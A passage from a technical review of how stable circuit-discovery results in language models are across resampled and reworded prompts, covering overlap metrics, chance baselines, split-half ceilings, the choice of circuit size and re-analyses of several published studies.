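$$\text{Reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

| Measurement with EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 3.9% |
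| Overlap between tasks (J) | 0.56 | near zero for most pairs |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The last row compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five. For heads and MLP blocks the two were almost equal, so removing a circuit found for addition hurt performance on science questions about as much as on addition. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. RelP gave the same contrast, with 78.4% reuse and an accuracy difference of 5.4 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 4.5% reuse and a difference of 26.8 points for neurons.

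A method can show high reuse of heads and MLP blocks without selecting them carefully. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and on average 20 to 24 of the 24 components in an example's circuit are MLP blocks. If a method picked that many MLP blocks at random for each example and filled the remaining places with random heads, each block would appear in more than three-quarters of the circuits. All 26 would then enter the consensus, and reuse would be between 83% and 99%, depending on the task. The reported values for this model are 91% to 100%.

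The overlap between tasks has the same explanation. Gemma-2-2B's consensus circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks, and the other tasks' circuits contain about 21 on average. Sets of 24 and 21 blocks out of 26 must share at least 19. The observed J between these circuits is about 0.74. Random selection matched on component type would give about 0.71, while uniform random selection would give 0.05.

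In Llama-3.2-3B, the agreement is harder to attribute to component type because specific heads recur. For each task, between 29 and 46 heads appear in at least half of the examples, whereas random selection would put any particular head in only 6–8% of them. However, the six tasks' consensus circuits all share three of these heads, along with 14 MLP blocks. One of the three heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

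Li and Subramani also compared removing a consensus circuit with removing the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from outside the circuit. This is a good control when enough components remain outside the circuit. But Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit leaves out only two MLP blocks, and Llama-3.2-3B's leaves out none, so no properly matched set exists for either. The extra damage from removing those circuits is therefore weak evidence that their components matter more than others of the same type.

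Two further results show that components can recur across examples without performing the computation specific to the task. In a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, the share of components recurring in at least 95% of examples peaked at 44–67% early in training, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 learned features that recurred across indirect-object prompts in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

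The neuron results also need some caution because neuron circuits leave out attention heads, so the comparison changes the type of component as well as its size. Reuse of 3.9% is also above uniform chance, under which no neuron would appear in the circuits for half of the examples. Still, the contrast makes sense if every circuit includes the same MLP block but uses different neurons within it.

### Circuits of other tasks as a floor

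An analyst can use the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks as a baseline for stability. If circuits from paraphrases of one task overlap no more than this, their agreement may come entirely from components that the method selects for every task. Unlike a matched null, this baseline accounts for the method's selection biases without requiring the analyst to list them.

The other tasks' circuits used to set the floor must come from the same method and have the same size as the circuits being compared. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average J of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A floor computed with another method could therefore be far too low or too high.

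The choice of tasks also affects the floor. Hanna and colleagues found a J of 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which is almost the same task in reverse. Indirect object identification and two other tasks that involve keeping track of a situation averaged 0.27. If tasks share a mechanism, using one as the floor for another would subtract part of what the analyst wants to measure. Li and Subramani acknowledge that such sharing may be useful to the model, since general-purpose parts could help it handle new problems. It is safer to use several tasks, some unrelated and some with a similar prompt format, and to report the floor for each.

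### Split-half overlap as a ceiling

Two samples of prompts rarely give identical circuits, even when the wording is the same, so a J of 1 is an unrealistic target for paraphrases. A better target is split-half overlap, the agreement between circuits found on two random halves of the same prompts. Repeating the split many times shows how much this overlap varies with how the prompts are divided.

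Each half has only $N/2$ prompts, which doubles the variance of the noise in every average score. More components near the cut then change places, so split-half overlap tends to understate how well two full-size samples would agree. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the scores themselves. If the scores from the two halves have a correlation of $\rho$, and prompts contribute independent noise, the scores from two separate samples of $N$ prompts would have a correlation of

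$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.80 between halves becomes 0.89 for full samples. J has no equally simple formula because it depends on how many scores lie close to the cutoff.

This makes split-half overlap a conservative ceiling for claims that wording matters. If circuits from the full original and paraphrased sets overlap less than circuits from the two halves, despite having twice as many prompts, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to conclude that wording doesn't matter. A paraphrased set usually keeps the same names and objects, so its errors resemble those of the original set, which raises the overlap further. Paraphrases could therefore match the split-half value even if the wording had a moderate effect.

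A fairer comparison uses only circuits found on half of the prompts. The two halves are A and B, and B′ is the paraphrased version of B. The overlap between the circuits from A and B shows the effect of changing the prompts, while the overlap between the circuits from A and B′ shows the effect of changing both the prompts and the wording. All three circuits come from the same number of prompts, and neither comparison reuses the same names in the same combinations.

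### Reading a result between the floor and the ceiling

When all circuits have the same size, their overlaps can be placed on a scale from the floor to the ceiling:

$$\text{position}=\frac{r_{\text{paraphrase}}-r_{\text{other tasks}}}{r_{\text{split-half}}-r_{\text{other tasks}}}.$$

Suppose each circuit has 200 edges. Circuits from two halves share 150 edges, those from a half and a paraphrased half share 142, and those from different tasks share 92. The paraphrase overlap's position between the other two is (142 − 92)/(150 − 92) = 50/58, or 0.86, so rewording removes about a seventh of the task-specific agreement. Using the Kuncheva index instead of the number of shared edges gives the same answer for any universe, because changing the universe applies the same linear rescaling to all three values. There is therefore no need to choose between a universe of 32,491 edges and one of 464.

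The three overlaps should still appear alongside the ratio, as these invented results for circuits of 200 edges show.

| Shared by two halves | Shared after rewording | Shared by different tasks | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 176 | 40 | The method finds much the same task-specific edges under both wordings |
| 180 | 176 | 170 | The circuits are stable, mostly because of edges that every task uses |
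| 180 | 100 | 40 | Rewording changes the circuit much more than resampling does |
| 60 | 58 | 40 | The scores are too noisy to determine the effect of rewording |

In the second and fourth rows, the floor and ceiling are so close that a few edges can change the ratio greatly. Feldhus and colleagues report that split-half overlap in Gemma-3-12B met or exceeded the overlap between different grading tasks. Where the two are equal, we cannot use the circuits to tell one task from another, even if they change little when the inputs are reworded.

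## How does the choice of k change the measured stability?

Most of the examples so far used circuits of 200 edges, but the same scores could also give a circuit of 20 or 2,000 edges. Changing k alters the measured stability even when the model, prompts and scores stay the same. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, because $k/d$ is higher. The cutoff may also fall between clearly different scores or among many similar ones. If the analyst sets a threshold or a performance target instead of k, different runs return circuits of different sizes, which also lowers their overlap.

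### Near-ties at the cut

Suppose two edges compete for the last place in a circuit. Their mean scores over all possible prompts are 0.10 and 0.09, and each edge's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation equal to its mean. This much variation is realistic, since Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half the mean with exact patching and often larger than the mean with EAP.

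Averaging over 100 independent prompts shrinks the standard deviations tenfold, to 0.010 and 0.009. If the errors of the two edges are independent, the difference between their averages has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.010^2+0.009^2}\approx 0.0135.$$

The weaker edge ranks higher whenever this difference is negative, which happens in about 23% of samples. Two runs disagree when only one ranks the edges correctly, which has a probability of 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%.

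| Prompts per run | Standard deviation relative to the mean | Weaker edge ranks higher | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 23% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 7% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 2% |

If both edges tend to score high on the same prompts, as edges on the same path might, their errors partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 between their scores would lower the 23% to about 15%.

### Crowds and gaps

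The same reasoning extends to a whole circuit. An edge belongs to one circuit but not the other when its two noisy averages fall on opposite sides of the cut. Let σ be the noise in each average and $g$ the number of edges per unit of score near the cut. Adding up the probability of a split over all the nearby edges gives an expected overlap of

$$r \approx k-\frac{g\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

With σ = 0.01 and 20 edges for every 0.01 of score, two 200-edge circuits share about 189 edges, so J is 0.89. With 100 edges for every 0.01 of score, they share about 144 and J falls to 0.56. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 would raise this J to 0.84. If no edge lies within several σ of the cut, noise does not swap any edges and the circuits are identical.

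Stability can therefore rise and fall several times as k increases. Suppose six of GPT-2 small's edges have high scores on some task, another 40 have the same modest score, and the other 32,445 have no effect, so their scores differ only by noise. The three groups' scores are too far apart for noise to mix them. The table gives the expected overlap between two runs and the indices calculated from it.

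| k | Edges shared | J | Kuncheva index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 16 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 46 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 46 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 | 12,318 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

A cut at k = 26 goes through the middle of the modest group, so each run keeps a random half of it. J is 0.44 there and again at k = 20,000, where nearly all the overlap is due to chance. The Kuncheva index distinguishes these two cases, but it also dips at 26 because correcting for chance doesn't undo the effect of a badly placed cut.

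### Rules that let k vary

Suppose that 200 edges score above a threshold of 0.10, and that the number of edges above any threshold is inversely proportional to it. If a paraphrase raises every score by 25%, 250 edges now score above 0.10. The first circuit lies entirely inside the second, but J is only 0.80. Keeping the top 200 edges for each input would give a J of 1, because the paraphrase doesn't change the order of the scores.

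A faithfulness target has a similar problem wherever adding edges barely improves faithfulness. If 100 more edges raise faithfulness by only 0.01 near the target, a measurement error of 0.02 changes the circuit's size by 200 edges.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, measured how much k changes with the performance target. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One of their extraction methods ranks a model's components and searches for the smallest k at which the top k components keep the loss (prediction error) within a budget. Loosening the budget from 0.04 to 0.20 reduced the average circuit from 62,173 components to 40,566. Two circuits of those sizes cannot have a J above 0.65.

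The budget also changed which models appeared to have the largest circuits. Models trained on a full curriculum before reinforcement learning ranked first in circuit size at a budget of 0.04, but second at each of the four looser budgets. Performance was not fully fixed either, because only 30% of the extractions met the strictest budget and 76% met the loosest. When an extraction missed its budget, the procedure kept the circuit with the lowest loss it had found.

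When a method ranks its components, the analyst can separate differences in size from differences in membership by cutting both lists to the length of the shorter circuit. In the threshold example, this would raise J from 0.80 to 1. Cutting the lists this way doesn't work for ACDC, which returns an unordered set of edges.

### Heads, neurons and edges

Changing the unit of analysis changes both k and d. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Keeping the top 10% therefore gives circuits of about 23 to 119 heads and blocks, or about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. Because the proportion is the same, random circuits have an expected J of 0.05 in both cases. Yet heads and blocks recurred across examples far more than neurons did, and that gap would remain after a correction for uniform chance.

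Both results can be correct, but neither can replace the other. With learned features, even d is partly a design choice, because whoever trains the dictionary decides how many features it has.

Converting circuits to coarser units can also make unrelated circuits appear to agree. Two random circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small have an expected J of 0.003. If each circuit is instead represented by the heads its edges lead into, it covers about 92 of the 144 heads, and the expected J rises to roughly 0.6. Edge-level and head-level results from the same run therefore need separate chance baselines. The head-level baseline must be computed by drawing random edges and grouping them by head, not by drawing random heads.

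### A high overlap caused by ties

Sheng and Fu also compared the ten top-ranked heads of two trained models, an ordinary one and one whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. This compares different networks rather than equivalent inputs, but the top-ten cutoff works the same way.

Each head's score was the number of selected connections that pass through it. Mean J was 0.67 on problems that both models solved and 0.55 on near misses. This agreement appeared higher than chance. Drawing heads at random from those that ever reached a top ten gave about 0.2, with p below 0.001, and drawing connections at random and grouping them by head gave at most 0.25.

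But many heads had exactly the same count, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. It therefore tended to pick the same heads from each tied group for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, J fell to about 0.03. Neither random baseline had revealed the problem because neither reproduced the software's tie-breaking.

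As a further check, they adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights and summed the scores by head, which left no ties at the cutoff. The mean J across nine tasks was 0.00585, equal to the value if one task had one shared head and the others had none. Random selection from the models' 1,024 heads would give about 0.9 shared heads across all nine tasks.

Ties can arise in ordinary circuit studies too, because components active only before the corrupted token all score exactly zero. If k is larger than the number of components with nonzero scores, the software fills the remaining places with components that score zero, and if it takes them in a fixed order, it picks the same ones in every run. Breaking ties at random several times would reveal this, and so would excluding components that score zero. Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state their tie-breaking rule, extraction threshold,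 random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits.

### Plotting stability against k

Once every component has a score, calculating the overlap J at fifty values of k takes almost no extra compute. Plotting J against k alongside the chance value shows whether a result depends on one convenient choice of k. Adding the split-half overlap and the overlap with other tasks would show at which values of k the prompts contain enough information to detect an effect of wording.

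Li and Subramani's results show why it is useful to test several circuit sizes. Median reuse of heads and MLP blocks rose from 88.6% with the top 10% of components to 98.0% with the top 30%. At 10%, a preference for MLP blocks could explain most of the reuse in Gemma-2-2B. At 30%, a circuit in that model has about 70 components, of which only 26 can be MLP blocks. If random heads filled the other places, no head would appear in half of the circuits, and reuse would be about 37%. The larger circuits therefore suggest that particular heads also recur, though a preference for certain layers could account for some of this.

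J is always 1 when the circuit contains the whole network, and the Kuncheva index is undefined there. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect for faithfulness in a sweep over circuit sizes in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. When every edge is included, unfaithfulness is zero for all prompts, so it can't correlate with anything. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their edges, so the points on a long plateau are not independent confirmations.

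A curve of stability against k is not enough to choose which k to report. With J, stability could be highest when the circuit is the whole network. With a chance-corrected index, it could be highest for a few components that the method selects for every task, such as the last few MLP blocks. In the invented example above, cuts at 6 and 46 are both perfectly stable, so stability gives no reason to prefer either.

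Choosing the k with the highest measured stability exaggerates stability. Suppose the true value is 0.60 at each of twenty circuit sizes and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate would average 0.69. Errors at neighbouring sizes are correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. An analyst who chooses k this way should measure stability again on new runs.

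### Fixing k in advance

Choosing k before seeing the results removes this temptation and gives every circuit the same size, so J has no artificial ceiling. But a round number such as 200 is not based on the model. The cutoff may fall at a wide gap between component scores for one task and among many similar scores for another. The second task will then look less stable even if its strongest components are just as consistent. Fixing several sizes in advance reduces this risk, as Feldhus and colleagues do with the top 50, 100 and 200.

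An analyst can justify the choice of k by measuring faithfulness on held-out prompts, which were not used to score the components. The analyst finds the smallest k at which circuits reach the target faithfulness and uses it for every run, because setting k separately for each run would make the circuits differ in size again. The chosen k still depends on how the analyst measures faithfulness, and performance is often nearly flat over a wide range of sizes.

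A medical study shows a benefit and a risk of this approach. In *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection for a Risk Prediction Model*, Cueto-López, García-Ordás and colleagues (2024) ranked 100 possible risk factors for colorectal cancer by six methods and tested classifiers that used from one to all 100 of them. The best classifier used 41 factors and had a 69.3% chance of ranking a patient above a healthy person, compared with 66.7% when it used all 100. The most stable ranking method, based on random forests, was not the one that predicted best. The rankings came from random samples of the same people on whom the researchers tested the classifiers, so the gain from stopping at 41 is probably somewhat overstated. Choosing k on the prompts that produced the scores would likewise make a circuit look better than it is.

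### Comparing whole rankings

Another option is to avoid the cut altogether. Spearman's rho compares the rank of every component in two runs:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{f=1}^{d}(a_f-b_f)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $a_f$ and $b_f$ are the ranks of component $f$. It is zero on average for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho to Measure the Stability*, proved that its average over all pairs of runs equals

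$$1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_f s_f^2}{(d^2-1)/12},$$

where $s_f^2$ is the variance of a component's rank across runs. This has the same form as Φ, with ranks in place of zeros and ones. In their example, three runs rank five features as (5, 3, 1, 4, 2), (4, 3, 1, 5, 2) and (5, 3, 2, 4, 1). The mean variance is 0.27, random ranking would give 2, and stability is therefore 0.87.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) applies rho to the scores of more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B. Across subtasks of two-number addition, less stable rankings were associated with larger fluctuations in the model's accuracy. This result doesn't depend on a choice of k. But rho weights a change at the bottom of the ranking as much as an equal change at the top, and in a sparse circuit nearly all the edges are at the bottom.

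Rho over all edges can be low when the circuit is stable and high when it is unstable, as two invented cases for GPT-2 small show. In the first, two runs rank the top 200 edges identically and the other 32,291 at random, so rho is 0.02 even though the top-200 circuits are the same. In the second, the runs agree on everything except the order of the top 1,000 edges, which is random. Rho is then 0.99997, but the two top-200 circuits share only about 40 edges, for a J of 0.11.

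### Giving more weight to the top

Rank-biased overlap concentrates on the top of the list without a sharp cut. If $r_n$ is the number of components that two runs share among their top $n$, then

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{n\ge1}p^{\,n-1}\,\frac{r_n}{n}.$$

The parameter $p$, called persistence, sets how quickly the weights decline. The average depth is $1/(1-p)$, which is 10 for $p=0.9$ and 200 for $p=0.995$. For random rankings of many components, the expected value is about $1/[(1-p)d]$, which is $k/d$ with $k$ replaced by the average depth. Persistence therefore plays the same role as $k$ but reduces the weights gradually instead of cutting them off, and the analyst still has to choose it and report the chance value.

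Sheng and Fu used this measure when they repeated an extraction on the same model and ranked groups of connections. The top-ten sets had a J of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selection gave 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model. A baseline that high implies there were only about a dozen groups to choose from, so almost any two top tens would overlap heavily. Rank-biased overlap was 0.86 to 0.88 in both models, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings. The order of the groups was therefore repeatable even in the sparse model, where membership in the top ten carried almost no information.

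The Jensen–Shannon measure, proposed in *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection*, turns each ranking into a set of weights that add up to 1. In a list of length k, the component at rank $i$ receives

$$w_i=\frac1{2k}\left(1+\frac1i+\frac1{i+1}+\dots+\frac1k\right).$$

In a 200-edge circuit, the first edge counts about seven times as much as the last. The measure then calculates how far the runs' weights diverge from their average, divides by the divergence expected from random rankings, and subtracts the result from 1. All lists must have the same length.

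In simulations that selected the top 600 of 2,000 features, lists sharing about 350 features had a Kuncheva index of about 0.40 regardless of where they disagreed, while the Jensen–Shannon measure was lower when they disagreed near the top. When every list contained the same 600 features in random order, the Jensen–Shannon measure was slightly above 0.90, so for long lists it depends much more on which features are included than on their order.

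The correction for chance has a flaw that matters for sparse circuits. It assumes that the average over random runs is spread evenly across all components, which requires many runs. The simulations used 100 runs, each selecting nearly a third of the features, so the assumption held. For two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small that share nothing, the unranked version of the formula gives

$$1-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(32{,}491/200)}=0.86.$$

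Even a hundred circuits with no edge in common would score 0.10. Anyone using the measure on a few sparse circuits should estimate the chance value by simulating the same number of runs.

### Weighting components by their scores

Méloux and colleagues suggest that weighted measures might reveal a stable functional core in circuits whose outer parts change. Weighting by score, as Hamer and Dupont's index does, can also reduce how much a poorly chosen k lowers the measured stability. In the invented example with three groups of edges, suppose the six strong edges score 1 each and the 40 modest ones score 0.1 each. When k is 26, two runs share 62% of their edges but 88% of their total score. When k is 100, they share 46% of their edges and nearly all of their score, provided the noise is small.

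The drawback of weighting is that a few large scores can determine the result. Even if the runs had none of the modest edges in common at the cut of 26, they would still share 75% of the score. A researcher whose explanation depends on one of those modest edges would learn little from the weighted figure. If a method gives large scores to the same MLP blocks on every task, weighting will also make its circuits look more stable without making them more specific to the task.

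Correlating raw scores has the same weakness. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) uses Pearson's correlation between the patching scores of attention heads to compare arithmetic subtasks in Gemma-2-2B. If one of that model's 208 heads scored 1 in two runs and the other heads' scores were only independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation would be about 0.98, even though the runs agreed on only one head.

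Weighting edges by their scores does not completely remove the need for a cutoff. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 200 edges with an average score of 0.1 has a total score of 20, while the remaining 32,291 edges total about 32 even if they average only 0.001. A weighted index over the whole graph would therefore give these tiny scores, which may be mostly noise, more weight than the circuit.

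## How stable have circuits proved across equivalent inputs?

Most published measurements of how much circuits overlap across different samples or wordings of the same task date from 2026. Méloux and colleagues compared several kinds of input change. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned variant for indirect object identification, the later-year task and subject–verb agreement. They bootstrapped each data set 100 times, generated new data sets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts for every task except agreement, whose prompts they considered too simple to reword.

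Mean J was 0.561 under bootstrapping, 0.790 on fresh data sets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Some disagreement was to be expected because edge scores vary so much from prompt to prompt. It is strange, though, that resampling the same prompts appears to change a circuit far more than replacing or rewording them all. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a fresh data set is also a finite sample, so its circuit should fluctuate for the same reason.

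The table breaks the averages down by model. Its second column gives the size of the circuit that EAP-IG finds on the original data.

| Task and model | Edges | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
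| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

### Why bootstrapping came out worst

The missing agreement results do not explain the order. On the five rows that have all three values, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so bootstrapping scores even lower than in the published averages. The agreement results had raised the bootstrap average, partly because GPT-2 small's circuit has a single edge and scores 1.00 whenever the method finds that same edge again.

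The repeated prompts in a bootstrap sample are a more tempting explanation, yet they add no extra noise to an average. If an edge's score has variance σ² across prompts, its average over $N$ fresh prompts has variance σ²/N. Its average over a bootstrap sample of the same size varies around the original data set's average with an expected variance of

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

which is practically the same. Statisticians use the bootstrap precisely because it imitates drawing new data. For data sets of equal size and kind, the bootstrap and fresh-data columns should therefore be close.

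J changes in large steps when circuits are small. Swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers it to 0.75, and swapping three lowers it to 0.40. The two Llama models' bootstrap values of 0.39 and 0.34 on the indirect-object task therefore correspond to three or four swapped edges. But mean J is also lower under bootstrapping than on fresh data in the four Llama rows with 16 to 26 edges, at 0.53 compared with 0.71.

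A better clue is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 0.66 under bootstrapping and 0.15 on fresh data. Méloux and colleagues read such gaps as evidence that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. However, the circuit they found on the original data, without resampling, already had an error of 0.65. The instruction-tuned model shows the same pattern, with errors of 0.69 under bootstrapping, 0.22 on fresh data and 0.69 on the original data. So bootstrapping cannot have caused the high error. The original prompts must differ from the fresh ones in some other way, such as how they were generated or how many there were.

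Bootstrap samples probably contained fewer prompts than fresh data sets in at least one case. GPT-2 small's agreement circuit was the same single edge in every run, so its error can only have varied because the test prompts did. The error had a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across bootstrap samples, and a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points across fresh data sets. If the prompts were independent, these values imply about 150 prompts per bootstrap sample and 260 per fresh data set. Under the earlier approximation for near-ties, in which the number of mismatched edges is proportional to the noise, a difference of that size would raise a J of 0.66 to about 0.73. If the data sets for agreement in Llama-3.2-1B differed in the same proportion, that increase would be half the gap between its bootstrap and fresh-data results.

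The comparison between fresh data and paraphrase is more informative about the effect of wording. Across the five shared rows, paraphrase scores 0.80 and fresh data 0.75, but the whole difference comes from the later-year task in the instruction-tuned model. Without that row, paraphrase scores 0.79 and fresh data 0.81. On these two tasks, rewording the prompts changed the circuits about as much as drawing new prompts did.

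### Rewording the instructions to a judge

Feldhus and colleagues tested wording more directly, in models that grade text on a scale from 1 to 5. They used a version of EAP that scores each token position separately, and measured each edge's effect on the expected rating,

$$\text{EV}=\sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,P(\text{rating}=r).$$

The paraphrase experiment covered Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The models rated how grammatical a sentence was, how similar two sentences were, and whether one statement followed from another. A clean and a corrupted prompt had the same template and length but contained texts that deserved opposite ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

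For each task, Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuit for the original prompt with the circuits for their milder and stronger rewordings. The stronger rewording also renames the labels. The table gives each rewording's percentage overlap with the original circuit at the top 100 edges, next to the split-half overlap for the same model and task.

| Model and task | Two halves | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
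|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |
| Mean | 64.9 | 61.7 | 42.1 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data. The means support this, but the individual rows vary widely. They give the split-half ceiling as 65–80%, which omits the 34.9% for grammar in Gemma-3-12B. In the means, that low value obscures a difference found in four of the six rows, where rewording lowered the overlap by 8 to 18 points more than splitting the data did.

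Those four rows are stronger evidence that wording affects circuits than they look. Each half of the data contained only about 70 to 95 pairs of prompts and shared none with the other half. The reworded prompts contained the same texts as the originals, and the circuits came from all the available pairs. Both differences should have favoured the reworded circuits. This advantage may partly explain the entailment result for Qwen2.5-7B, where the reworded circuit did better than the halves, since that task had up to 500 pairs but Feldhus and colleagues capped it at 186 for the split-half test.

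Renaming the labels had a larger effect, with a reported further loss of 10 to 25 points. Averaged over the six rows, the loss was 21 points at the top 50 edges, 20 at the top 100 and 15 at the top 200. Single cases ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of 44. The largest loss was for similarity in Qwen2.5-7B at the top 50. Qwen2.5-7B lost more than Gemma-3-12B at every size, although its circuits were more stable under the milder rewording.

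At the top 100, circuits found before and after renaming overlap by 32–50%. Circuits for different grading tasks overlap by 24–49%, so a renamed prompt can yield a circuit no closer to the original than the circuit for another task. The model may still be grading grammar after the renaming. All the tasks ask for a rating in the same format, which makes the overlap between tasks unusually high, and their prompts also use different labels. A circuit that depends heavily on labels would produce both ranges of overlap.

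The labels may not account for the whole loss, because some of the questions changed as well. The entailment question changed from "how logically consistent is the hypothesis?" to how far Statement B follows from Statement A. A reader might answer those two questions differently for a pair of unrelated statements. The method may also add to the loss. It ranks edges separately at each token position and ignores position only when it compares circuits, so a label with more tokens could split an edge's effect across several positions and drop that edge below the cutoff.

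After the labels changed, 39–66% of components were common to both circuits, compared with 18–56% of edges. Feldhus and colleagues infer that the model uses the same components even when the edges between them change. Some of the difference arises because components are a coarser unit than edges, but chance alone does not produce component overlaps this high. When they compared discovery methods in these models, 99% of random sets of 200 edges had a component overlap below roughly 10%.

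### More examples, and larger models

Feldhus and colleagues also directly measured the effect of more data, which few studies have done. In Gemma-3-12B, split-half overlap for rating the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews rose from 22.4% with 145 pairs of prompts to 46.5% with 500. The larger data set reduces the sampling noise in each half's averages by 46%. If the number of mismatched edges fell by the same proportion, the overlap would rise to 49%. The measured overlap is close to this estimate, so the circuit at 145 pairs was unstable mostly because the data set was small.

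The same tests covered five models at matched numbers of pairs, with these results at the top 100 edges.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Helpfulness | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 43.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4 | – | 77.1 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9 | 64.8 | 77.2 | 25.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.6 | 30.7 | 58.9 | 28.7 | 34.3 |

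Model family matters more here than size. The two Qwen models average 63% and 64% over the five tasks, while the two Gemma models average 45% and 37%. Méloux and colleagues report that stability is worse in larger models, but their only informative comparison between GPT-2 small and Llama is on the indirect-object task, where the Llama circuits have a third as many edges. On fresh data, the base Llama model almost matches GPT-2 small, at 0.86 against 0.88.

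Feldhus and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3-27B has several equivalent routes to a rating and that circuit discovery finds different ones on each half of the data. They note that component overlap remains high in that model, at about 65% for grammar and 67% for similarity. Equivalent routes would produce this pattern, but so would noisy edge scores among a limited number of active components. Telling the two apart would require showing that the alternative edges can replace each other, or that the disagreement persists with many more pairs.

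Overlap does not guarantee a circuit's quality. Gemma-3-12B's circuits for helpfulness and reviews overlap across halves of the data several times more than randomly selected circuits would, yet restoring their top 200 edges in a corrupted run recovers almost none of the rating.

### Attribution graphs for differently worded questions

Some newer methods select learned features instead of heads and edges. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the MLP blocks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An attribution graph shows which features influenced the model's answer to one prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) built such graphs for Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of about 2.5 million features.

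Their questions concerned 97 entities, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas or the author of the book in which a character appears. For each entity they wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer. They report mean overlaps between phrasings of 0.47 for American states, 0.36 for products, 0.31 for books and 0.29 for paintings, all far above chance.

These overlaps seem to compare questions about different entities, with different answers, rather than phrasings of the same question. Birardi and Paulo list 1,225 pairs for the states, which is exactly the number of pairs that 50 states can form with each other (50 × 49 / 2). Comparing five phrasings of each state's question would give ten pairs per state, or 500 in total. The counts for the other three domains, 210, 91 and 66, are likewise the numbers of pairs among 21, 14 and 12 entities, and the four groups add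 up to 97 entities.

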